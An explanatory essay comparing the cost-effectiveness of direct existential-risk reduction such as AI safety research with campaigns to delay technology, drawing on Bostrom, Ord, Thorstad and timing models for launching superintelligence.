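# Reducing existential risk directly or slowing technology: which does more per dollar

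## What is compared, and in what units

An *existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some are natural, such as an asteroid strike. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to end it in the next hundred. Most of the worry therefore concerns technologies such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who want to lower the risk can fund work that makes a dangerous technology safer or try to slow the technology down.

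A donor worried about AI could spend $10 million on research into keeping AI systems under human control, or on a campaign for a law or treaty that delays the most advanced systems by some months. A government faces the same choice with larger sums, and can impose the delay itself. Comparing the two options requires a common unit of risk and some account of how a month of delay changes that risk. It also requires deciding whose costs to count, because the donor funds only the campaign, while the delay imposes costs on everyone else.

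### Four ways to lower the risk

*Targeted risk reduction*, such as AI safety research, vaccines, and shelters, lowers a particular existential risk without delaying technology. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which introduced the idea of existential risk, gave modest examples, including surveys of near-Earth asteroids, stockpiles of antidotes, and a public watchdog that could commission reviews of risky physics experiments before anyone ran them.

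A *halt* is a stop to the development of a technology, either for a fixed period or permanently. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, made a well-known early case for one in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He wanted scientists to give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called "relinquishment". He feared that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would require neither scarce materials nor the resources of a state. The American decision to abandon biological weapons gave him hope. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

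*Delay* is how much later a technology arrives than it otherwise would, whether because of a pause or slower progress. The delay may differ from the length of the pause. After a six-month pause, for example, developers may make up some of the lost time with better computers than they had before, so the delay is less than six months.

Slowing technology in general is much less targeted than reducing existential risk directly, because it delays vaccines as well as engineered pathogens. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of how the pace of progress affects survival, suggests that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than speeding or slowing all research would.

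*Differential technological development* means holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, so that protection comes first. Bostrom proposed it in 2002 because a complete ban on a commercially attractive technology looked nearly impossible in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. An incomplete ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a nanobot that copies itself in the wild. Even without a complete ban, governments and funders can still affect how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

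The principle of differential development does not settle which technologies to hold back. In 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help against other dangers and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway. Campaigns to delay AI and grants for safety research are both part of differential development, so the practical question for a donor is which would do more with the next dollar.

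The definition of existential risk also rules out permanently stopping technological progress as a safe option. Humanity would lose most of what it could have become, which Bostrom counts as an existential disaster in its own right.

### How risk builds up

The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time in a simple way. Suppose the rate is 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in the year is slightly lower, about 11 percent, because the later months only matter if the world gets through the earlier ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the general rule as

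survival probability = e^(−X)

where X is the cumulative hazard, or in the language of calculus the area under the curve of the hazard rate. With X = 0.12, survival comes to 0.887 and catastrophe to 11.3 percent. The gap between the two measures is small over a year and grows with time. After 100 months at 1 percent, the cumulative hazard is 1, but the chance of catastrophe is 63 percent. A published case is the British government's Stern Review of 2006 on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom gives the equivalent as 9.5 percent over a century.

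The effect of delay on total risk depends on where the risk comes from. *State risk* builds up with each year spent in a vulnerable condition. Nuclear war is the standard example, because every year that the arsenals exist adds some risk. *Transition risk* comes from the step to a new technology. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also calls it step risk and treats superintelligent AI as the main case. The risk jumps when someone builds the first such system, then stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence can remove the other dangers.

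Delay lets state risk keep building up, but its effect on transition risk is less obvious. If the first superintelligent system would have a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster in 2030, delaying it to 2035 leaves that chance at 10 percent if nobody learns or prepares anything in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about acceleration: running a dangerous experiment sooner doesn't change its risk if everything else stays the same. So delay can reduce transition risk only through what people do with the extra time. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) separates two uses of that time: learning whether the technology is harmful, and reducing the harm by building institutions or developing remedies such as vaccines and AI safety research.

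Both of the donor's options depend on *safety productivity*, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard of later systems. Someone who thinks safety research achieves little has reason to doubt both the research grant and a pause meant mainly to give researchers more time. That person might still favor a permanent halt, or a delay that gives governments time to write rules.

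McAleese guesses that each year of research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. By the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, a year's exposure to natural risks adds only about 0.0001 of a percentage point. On these figures, waiting a year reduces risk far more than it adds. But the first figure is little more than a guess, and the comparison leaves out other man-made risks, which could make waiting increase risk overall.

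If the hazard rate stays at any fixed level above zero forever, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain. Humanity can survive over the very long run only if the rate eventually falls toward zero. Many writers on the subject believe that it will, and that humanity is now in a *time of perils*, a limited period of unusually high existential risk that will be followed by low risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted this rather than argued for it, and they intend their model partly as an argument for it.

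### Cost per basis point

A *basis point* is one hundredth of a percentage point. Some donors who care about existential risk price their options in dollars per basis point of risk removed. *01% Fund* (2022), a proposal for a new grantmaker, is named after the unit. The fund would have backed projects that could each remove at least one basis point if all went well, for $100 million to $1 billion. The proposer later called those prices "relatively off-the-cuff".

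For targeted work the calculation is

cost per basis point = money spent ÷ basis points removed

A campaign for delay needs more terms, because it may fail and because delay is only a means:

cost per basis point = C / (p × m × r)

Here C is the cost of the campaign, p its chance of success, m the months of delay if it succeeds, and r the basis points of risk that each month of delay removes. To use invented figures, if a $10 million campaign has a 1 percent chance of causing a six-month delay, and each month removes 10 basis points, the campaign removes 0.6 basis points on average. That is about $17 million per basis point.

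Each term is easy to get wrong. Because a delay might have happened anyway, p should be only the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of one. m should count months of delay worldwide, so a law that holds up developers in one country while others carry on may add very few. r is the safety gained in a month of delay minus the risk that builds up during that month, so it can be negative.

It also changes over time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) simulates a period of rapid AI progress in which developers can pause to do safety research. A month's pause at the very start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks with each month developers wait, and a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the hazard, because by then the existing model is already dangerous to keep running and safety research has little future hazard left to reduce. The formula is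 therefore correct only if r is the average over the particular months of delay that the campaign would win.

One way to misread basis points is to confuse percentage points with percent. If total risk is 10 percent, cutting it by one percentage point removes 100 basis points, while cutting it by 1 percent of its current level removes only 10.

How much removing one risk lowers total risk depends on the other risks. A commenter on the *01% Fund* proposal imagines a project that eliminates an independent 1 percent risk. If nothing else threatens humanity, the project reduces total risk by 100 basis points. If the other risks add up to 99 percent, it reduces total risk from 99.01 to 99 percent, or by only 1 basis point. A donor who is very pessimistic about AI should therefore expect few basis points from biosecurity, however good the biosecurity work is. The effect is smaller when the other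 risks are low. If the risk is 1 percent a month for a year, removing one month's risk lowers the year's total by about 89 basis points rather than 100.

The size of a reduction in risk also depends on the period over which it is measured. SoGive, a group that recommends charities to donors, works through an example in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*. Suppose humanity could last another 800,000 years at most, with the same risk in every century. Lowering the risk over that whole span by one basis point, from near certainty to 99.99 percent, would mean cutting the risk in each century from one in six (Ord's estimate for the present one) to about 11 in 10,000, a cut of about 1,656 basis points per century. In a time of perils, a basis point of risk over the whole span is much closer to a basis point of risk this century, because most of the risk that humanity will ever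 face falls in the current period. Unless a source says otherwise, a basis point normally means a basis point of risk this century.

### Marginal and average returns

Suppose the first $1 billion spent on a problem removed ten basis points of risk, at an average price of $100 million each. The next $100 million may well remove much less than one basis point, because researchers tend to do the easiest work first. A donor deciding today needs the marginal price, meaning the price of the next basis point.

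In *Where I am donating in 2025*, a donor who favors a pause in frontier AI development suggests that cost-effectiveness may be inversely proportional to the money already invested, as it would be if benefits grew with the logarithm of spending. An extra dollar would then do ten times as much for a cause with a tenth of the funding of an equally promising one. This would favor campaigns for delay if they have had much less money than safety research.

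The rule is rough and may not suit either option well. McAleese expects diminishing returns in safety research, but also thinks later work may be worth more, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system as superintelligence gets closer. Returns on political campaigns are uneven because a law either passes or doesn't, so the first million dollars may change nothing while the last million decides the vote. For a campaign already under way, the marginal cost per basis point is 1/(q × m × r), where q is how much one more dollar raises the chance of success. Estimating q is probably harder than estimating p.

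### Donor cost and social cost

*Donor cost* is what the funder of a measure or campaign pays. *Social cost* is what everyone gives up because of the measure, including what they lose when benefits arrive later. For a research grant the two are close, since the main cost to society is the money and the researchers' time. For delay, the social cost can be far higher. Suppose the invented $10 million campaign has a 1 percent chance of delaying a technology worth $1 trillion a year by six months. Success would cost society about $500 billion, so the expected social cost is $5 billion, or 500 times what the donor spent. Including it raises the price per basis point from $17 million to more than $8 billion.

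A philanthropist needs the donor cost to work out how far a budget will go, but that figure is not enough to judge whether the delay is a good idea. A government has to consider the social cost, which is larger and falls on its citizens. Even a large social cost does not necessarily make the delay a bad idea, because the benefit may be larger, and the size of the benefit depends on which people are counted.

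A *person-affecting view* counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An *impersonal view* also counts the value of future people whose existence depends on our choices. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, removing one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 lives on average, by the arithmetic in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*. Bostrom puts the number of lives that could still be lived on Earth at 10^16 or more, assuming a billion people at a time for a billion years. If those lives count too, one basis point is worth at least a trillion lives, and delaying a new technology by a few months matters very little by comparison. The delay matters much more on the person-affecting view, because some people alive today would die before the technology's benefits reached them.

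## Moral arguments: how much delay a reduction in risk is worth

On the impersonal view, a donor can measure the losses from delay and from extinction in the same unit, the number of good lives that are never lived. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) does this and concludes that hurrying matters very little compared with surviving, although it opens like a case for hurrying.

### The cost of arriving late

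Stars give off energy that a more advanced civilization could use to support people, and nearly all of it now goes to waste. Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If people could live as simulated minds on computers powered by these stars, each star would supply about 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain needs about 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at a time, so every century of delay would mean about 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. A more cautious estimate assumes 10 billion biological humans per star and no simulated minds, and still puts the loss at more than 10 trillion lives for each second of delay.

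Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want total well-being to be as large as possible, should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, even though faster technology could let humanity settle the stars sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it would lose only a small part of the settled future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

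The figure is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the settled future would last T years and produce value u in each of them, and humanity has a chance P of getting that far. The expected value is P × u × T. If the end date is fixed, a delay of D years costs P × u × D, while one percentage point of extra survival adds 0.01 × u × T. The two are equal when

D = 0.01 × T / P

If T is a billion years and P is close to 1, D is 10 million years. If P is 80 percent, D is 12.5 million years. The value per year, u, cancels out, so the comparison depends on how long the future lasts but not on how many lives each year contains. If humanity lasts a million years, about the typical lifespan of a species, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth about 10,000 years of delay.

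The result also depends on counting a life in the far future as much as one today. If well-being were discounted at 1 percent a year, an endless future would be worth only about 100 times the present year, so reducing risk by one percentage point would be worth about one year of delay. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord rejects this kind of discounting. Experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit, and he sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live.

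### What this means for a donor

The invented campaign described earlier would delay a technology by six months and remove 60 basis points of risk if it succeeded. Six months is half a billionth of a billion-year future, while removing 60 basis points of risk saves an expected 0.6 percent of that future, or 12 million times as much. Society would lose $500 billion, but on the impersonal view this hardly affects the comparison. The choice between the campaign and other ways to reduce risk therefore depends on the donor's cost, which was about $17 million per basis point for the campaign. A research grant would be a better use of the donor's money if it removed risk at $10 million per basis point, but not at $30 million.

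Bostrom's argument implies that reducing existential risk can justify a long delay, but it doesn't show that delay reduces risk. By his arithmetic, a pause that removes no risk is an enormous waste. In 2003 he told utilitarians to minimize existential risk. In 2013 he recast this as "maxipok", the rule of maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, and called it a rule of thumb that other moral aims can override. Neither version favors a treaty over a vaccine, or the reverse, without an estimate of how much risk each would remove.

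Delay still has one large downside on this view: it might never end, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions that this could happen, for example, under a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Research grants rarely carry this danger, but if a campaign for a temporary pause had a one in 1,000 chance of producing such a regime, that alone would add about 10 basis points of risk.

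### If only living people count

The comparison changes for someone who holds a person-affecting view and does not think it is a loss if possible people are never born. Bostrom's advice to such a person depends on whether anyone alive today could live long enough to benefit from humans settling the galaxy.

If only people alive today count, and none of them will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. Bostrom put the loss at an average of 40 years for each of the six billion or so people then alive, or 240 billion years of life. He considered this a disaster on roughly the scale of poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would still be very important, but it would have to compete with other causes, and each donor's best choice would depend on where that donor could do the most good.

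Some people now alive might survive to see aging cured. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent, because technological forecasters have a poor record. Those who did survive could gain perhaps billions of years of subjective life. That possibility makes extinction worse. It also makes delay worse, since a person who dies of old age a year before the breakthrough loses as much as one who dies in a catastrophe. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh faster progress against a lower risk of extinction.

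Suppose, as a rough approximation, that 1 percent of the people now alive die in each year of waiting, and that everyone who lives until the technology arrives gains an extremely long life. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is then worth about one year of delay, rather than 10 million. The invented campaign removes 10 basis points of risk per month of delay, but deaths during the wait offset about 8.3 of them. Its cost therefore rises from $17 million to about $100 million per basis point. The cost per basis point of a research grant that delays nothing stays the same, so the person-affecting view favors targeted work whenever the two options start out equally cost-effective. In 2026 Bostrom built this trade-off into a full timing model.

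### When faster progress also brings the end closer

The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* assumes that humanity will end on a fixed date, so every year of delay is a year lost. Ord asks what happens if the end date moves too. He plots the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the total value of the future. Advancing all progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left, and delaying progress shifts it to the right.

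Write v₀ for the value of a year at today's level, vₑ for the value of a year at the very end, and δ for the number of years by which progress advances. The gain is approximately

(vₑ − v₀) × δ if the end date is fixed

−v₀ × δ if the end date moves forward as well

If humanity's end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final level, which could be far better. If the end date moves too, humanity loses a year at today's level without gaining one later. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Delay in this case adds a year at today's level.

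Which formula applies depends on what finally ends humanity. Faster progress doesn't change when the sun will die, an asteroid will hit or a supervolcano will erupt, but it brings forward a nuclear war or a technology that leads to extinction soon after someone invents it. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that historians can show how much progress has improved people's lives without addressing whether it also shortens humanity's future.

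The second formula has an exception. Faster progress can again be the better choice if jumping ahead by a year also avoids that year's dangers. This can happen with state risk but not with transition risk, because the dangerous step has to be taken at any speed.

Even when advancing progress is good, its value, unlike that of reducing existential risk, doesn't grow with the length of the future, because neither formula contains that length. Ord finds that if the future lasts a million years, a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term, and he thinks the latter is much easier to achieve. This matches Bostrom's result, which assumed a longer future. The exception would be a future in which value rises exponentially until the end, which Ord considers unlikely, as he explains in *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*.

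Bostrom's assumption is close to the worst case for a delay. If the world later makes up the lost time, the loss depends on how good life is when it catches up. If it catches up within a few decades, before the largest gains arrive, little is lost. But Ord's formulas describe changes to all progress at once, and no real campaign would slow everything equally. Ord suggests that if uniform progress turns out to be harmful, the remedy would be to advance moral and institutional progress and perhaps delay technology, which is an argument for differential development.

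### If the risk never falls

The most serious objection to the 10-million-year figure concerns the length of the future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully and that donors should maximize expected value, then asks what happens if existential risk is high now and stays high.

His simplest model gives each century the same value v and the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is

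v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, this comes to only 4v, or four centuries' worth of human life. At 0.1 percent it is 999v. Now suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. At its end, the survivors have this century's value and an expected future behind them worth v/r in total. Multiplying the two gives

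f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on the starting level of risk. Halving it from 20 to 10 percent is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2 to 1 percent. Removing the century's risk completely adds at most one century.

A donor who pays for each basis point of risk reduction gets less value for the money as the risk rises. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. That equals the value of half a century if the risk is 2 percent, but only five years if it is 20 percent. At 20 percent, a delay that wiped out all the value of the years it lasted would therefore be worthwhile only if it were shorter than five years per percentage point removed, which is far less than 10 million years.

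Changing the model raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, reducing this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5 centuries. If an action instead reduces the risk in every future century by a tenth, it is worth five-ninths of a century, and even a reduction of nine-tenths is worth only 45 centuries. In each case, the benefit would be much larger if the initial risk were low.

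What does rescue the argument is a time of perils that ends soon. If the risk is 20 percent for N centuries and much lower ever after, then lowering it now raises the chance of reaching a long and safe future. Thorstad calculates what a one-tenth reduction in this century's risk, from 20 to 18 percent, would be worth in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
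|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Even the best case in the table makes a percentage point worth only 80 centuries (8,000 years) of delay, far less than Bostrom's 10 million years. For humanity to last a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about one in 10 million per century, about two million times lower than 20 percent. Anyone who uses Bostrom's exchange rate assumes a safe period of this kind.

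Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall that far. He argues that if new technology has made the present dangerous, newer technology could make the future even more dangerous. He also thinks the gains from humanity growing wiser would be too small. A country with 5 percent of the world's population bears about a twentieth of the losses from extinction, so uniting all countries would make safety at most 20 times as important to decision-makers. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks this century at one in 10,000, out of a total risk of one in six. A hostile superintelligence or a determined bioterrorist could probably reach Mars as well. Thorstad also criticizes an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety, though he ranks it among the best arguments available.

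### Replies to Thorstad

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could manage the other risks, because the question is too large for one article. In the discussion below Harris (2023), *Summary*, a commenter called Larks objects that most people who expect the perils to end do so mainly for this reason. Another commenter, titotal, defends the decision to keep the paper to one subject but comes to agree that the point needed more than a footnote. titotal also doubts that AI would remove nearly all risk forever, and shows that a smaller reduction would add much less value. An AI that permanently halved a 20 percent risk would raise the value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

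Other critics question the assumption that the risk stays constant. In the same discussion, Wei Dai asks what could plausibly threaten humanity with a 10 percent chance of extinction in every future century. Once a civilization has discovered nearly all possible technology, it could defend against every known danger without fear of new ones, unless some threat has no practical defense. Wei Dai puts the chance that our universe contains such a threat at perhaps 20 percent.

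*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that superintelligent AI is a transition risk, and that treating it as though it returned every century exaggerates the danger. Uncertainty about the annual extinction rate also matters. At the Stern Review's rate of 0.1 percent, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 percent, the chance is about 37 percent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances, which gives about 18 percent. A constant rate of about 0.017 percent a year would give the same result, which is much closer to Ng's 0.01 percent than to the Stern Review's 0.1 percent.

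In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) builds on this to argue that a donor who is 99 percent sure the future is short should still act largely on the other 1 percent, because most of the expected value lies there. The constant-risk model can therefore be a poor guide to what is at stake even if it is very probably right.

For example, if two centuries of peril at 20 percent risk each are followed by a risk of one in 10 million per century, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about 8 million years of delay. Someone who gives this scenario a 1 percent chance, and otherwise expects a constant 20 percent risk per century, should still accept a delay of about 80,000 years for that reduction. At a one-in-a-million chance, the scenario adds only eight years, about the same as the five that the constant-risk model gives on its own. Thorstad concedes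 that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils produces astronomical value on many assumptions. For that to hold, future centuries would have to be much better or more populous than this one, as they are in Bostrom's settled supercluster.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad argues that nobody has justified giving the time of perils hypothesis a probability of 1 percent. The hypothesis requires that risk is very high now, that it will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for a million years or more. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes, he says, and most of them deserve tiny probabilities. He also objects to answering every criticism by appealing to a small chance of enormous value, since each such appeal lowers the expected value by several orders of magnitude. Chappell replies that the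 numbers were only illustrative, and that Thorstad's original paper called the case for a time of perils inconclusive without arguing that its probability was negligible.

Chappell is right about the original paper, and a probability below one in a million seems hard to defend when the effect of advanced AI on other risks is so uncertain. But the 10-million-year figure shouldn't be accepted uncritically either, because a one-percentage-point reduction in risk could be worth anything from a few years of delay to millions, depending on how likely a lasting safe period is.

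This range has little effect on the donor's choice, because Thorstad's objection lowers the value of a basis point equally for a research grant and a campaign, and so doesn't change which removes more risk per dollar. It does make society's losses from delay matter somewhat more. Under a constant 20 percent risk, a delay that lost a full month's value would have to remove about 1.7 basis points of risk to be worthwhile, and a delay to a single technology would have to remove less. The invented campaign removes 10 basis points per month of delay, well above either threshold.

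Delay poses a different problem if humanity is in a time of perils that the delayed technology would end. Holding back an AI that could protect humanity from other dangers prolongs exposure to them. If those dangers carried a 20 percent risk per century, each year of waiting would add about 0.22 percentage points of risk, and the delay would have to reduce the risk from the AI itself by more than that.

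## Timing models: when waiting lowers the total risk

Timing models calculate the best date to launch a superintelligent AI by weighing the safety gained from a delay against the background risk it adds. Binder published a very simple one in 2021, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at nearly any mental task.) In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) builds a larger model that counts only people now alive. The best delay differs greatly between the two models.

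### When to launch

Binder's model asks only whether humanity reaches a good long-term future. Let λ be the background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from everything except AI, so that humanity survives to year t with probability e^(−λt). Let q(t) be the chance that a system launched in year t causes extinction. If the launch goes well, the model assumes that AI removes all other dangers for good. The chance of a good outcome is then

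W(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − q(t))

Each year of waiting reduces the chance of surviving until launch by the fraction λ, the annual background hazard, while safety work raises the chance that the launch is safe. Waiting therefore lowers the total risk as long as the chance of a safe launch grows by more than λ a year, relative to its current level. If that chance rises from 50 to 51 percent in a year, the relative gain is 2 percent, far more than a background hazard of 0.1 percent.

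A launch date requires some assumption about how fast AI gets safer. Suppose the launch risk falls at a constant rate k, so that q(t) = q₀e^(−kt). The proportional gain is then kq/(1 − q), and setting it equal to λ gives the risk at which to launch:

q* = λ / (λ + k)

With k at 10 percent a year and λ at 0.1 percent, q*, the launch risk at which to stop waiting, is about 1 percent. Starting from a launch risk of 50 percent, humanity should wait about 39 years. Its total chance of extinction would fall from 50 percent to just under 5 percent, most of it background risk during the wait. Starting from 10 percent, the wait would be 23 years, and q* would be the same.

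A higher background hazard justifies a riskier launch. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war might use that figure for λ, and would then launch once the risk fell to 9 percent. That would be decades too early for humanity as a whole. A safety advance that cut the risk from 15 to 8 percent might persuade such a government to launch immediately.

If safety research achieves nothing (k = 0), q* is 100 percent, which implies that humanity should launch immediately, however dangerous the system. This strange result follows from assuming that the background hazard λ never falls without AI. Extinction is then certain in the long run, so any chance of surviving a launch is better than waiting. If vaccines or arms treaties could lower λ, the case for launching a dangerous system would be much weaker.

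### Dangers that arrive during the wait

McAleese estimates both sides, taking most of the numbers from Ord. In 2022 McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If progress lowered that chance by one percentage point a year, solving the problem would take about 50 years.

Existing state risks are only a weak reason not to wait that long. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at one in 1,000 per century each. Natural risks add little. McAleese puts the total at about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 1/300 of the yearly gain from alignment research.

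Future technologies are a bigger problem. Ord puts the existential risk this century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 30 from unforeseen man-made dangers and one in 50 from other man-made dangers. Together these total about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese concludes that accelerating AI might reduce total risk if these other dangers are larger than the risk from AI, or growing.

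But comparing totals can mislead, because the case for one more year of delay depends on how much each risk changes during that year. Spread evenly, a risk of 8 percent a century is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, about a twelfth of the gain that McAleese expects from research. Adding the state risks gives a background hazard of about 0.09 percent a year, close to the value of λ used above. These figures still imply that humanity should wait for decades.

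The risks may not be spread evenly, however. Suppose a two-year delay to AI meant that cheap tools for engineering pathogens arrived before a protective superintelligence rather than after. The delay could then add as much as 3.3 percentage points of pandemic risk, while alignment research removed only two points of AI risk. This is the best argument for building superintelligence first, a strategy McAleese calls "reordering". But hurrying leaves less time for alignment research. Slowing the other dangerous technologies along with AI would keep superintelligence first without losing that time, though it would take far more international coordination.

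Delay could also make AI itself more dangerous. If computer chips keep getting cheaper during a pause, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some too small to employ safety researchers. McAleese expects this "hardware overhang" to worsen competition and make regulation harder. Slowing chip development too would avoid the problem, but chipmakers have strong reasons to resist. A campaign that delays only AI software may remove less risk per month than in the simple models.

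### If only the living count

Unlike *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The paper starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 more years to live on average. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they would have about 1,400. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

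(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the prize. If AI added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, it would drop to 33 percent.

The option of waiting changes the answer a great deal. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Expected remaining years of life are

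E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − q(t)) / m₁

The first term covers the years before launch and the second the years after it. With the same falling risk as before, life expectancy is highest if launch comes when the risk reaches

q* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

This is almost Binder's formula, with the ordinary death rate in place of the extinction hazard. The death rate is 25 times higher than the 0.1 percent hazard in the earlier example, so waiting does far more harm. If safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19 percent under the person-affecting model, and to about 1 percent under Binder's.

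The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch thresholds from the formula.

| Yearly cut in launch risk | Launch when risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
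| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent. If safety work cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of the population dies, so waiting isn't worthwhile. If safety work cuts the risk by 90 percent a year, the risk falls to 1 percent after 20 months, and waiting longer gains little. The longest optimal wait in the column for this starting risk is just under ten years, when safety work cuts the risk by 7 or 8 percent a year.

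On the person-affecting view, people who are very pessimistic about safety research may want as little delay as people who are very optimistic. The exception is pessimists who also think that launching now would almost certainly end in doom. With a starting risk of 99 percent and safety progress of only 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 58 years.

### Discounting and risk aversion

These results assume that a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as one today. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years count as about 33, and the 40 years without AI as about 18. Life with AI is then worth less than twice as much as life without it, rather than 35 times as much, so people should be less willing to accept risk to get it. At a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. When the risk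 falls by half each year, discounting makes almost no difference because the wait is already short.

The best wait is shorter if life improves after launch. If each year of life became twice as good, that 29-year wait would fall back to zero. Discounting can then favor an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life to begin sooner.

Bostrom also allows for people who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, combining this risk aversion with discounting and a doubled quality of life gives a wait of 8.4 years and a 21 percent risk at launch. These additions barely change the simple model's recommendation, unsurprisingly, since every version counts only people alive today.

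### A short pause late in development

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate, though assuming that it does simplifies the models. Before AGI exists, researchers have to guess what the dangerous system will look like. Once it exists, they can study it directly in controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

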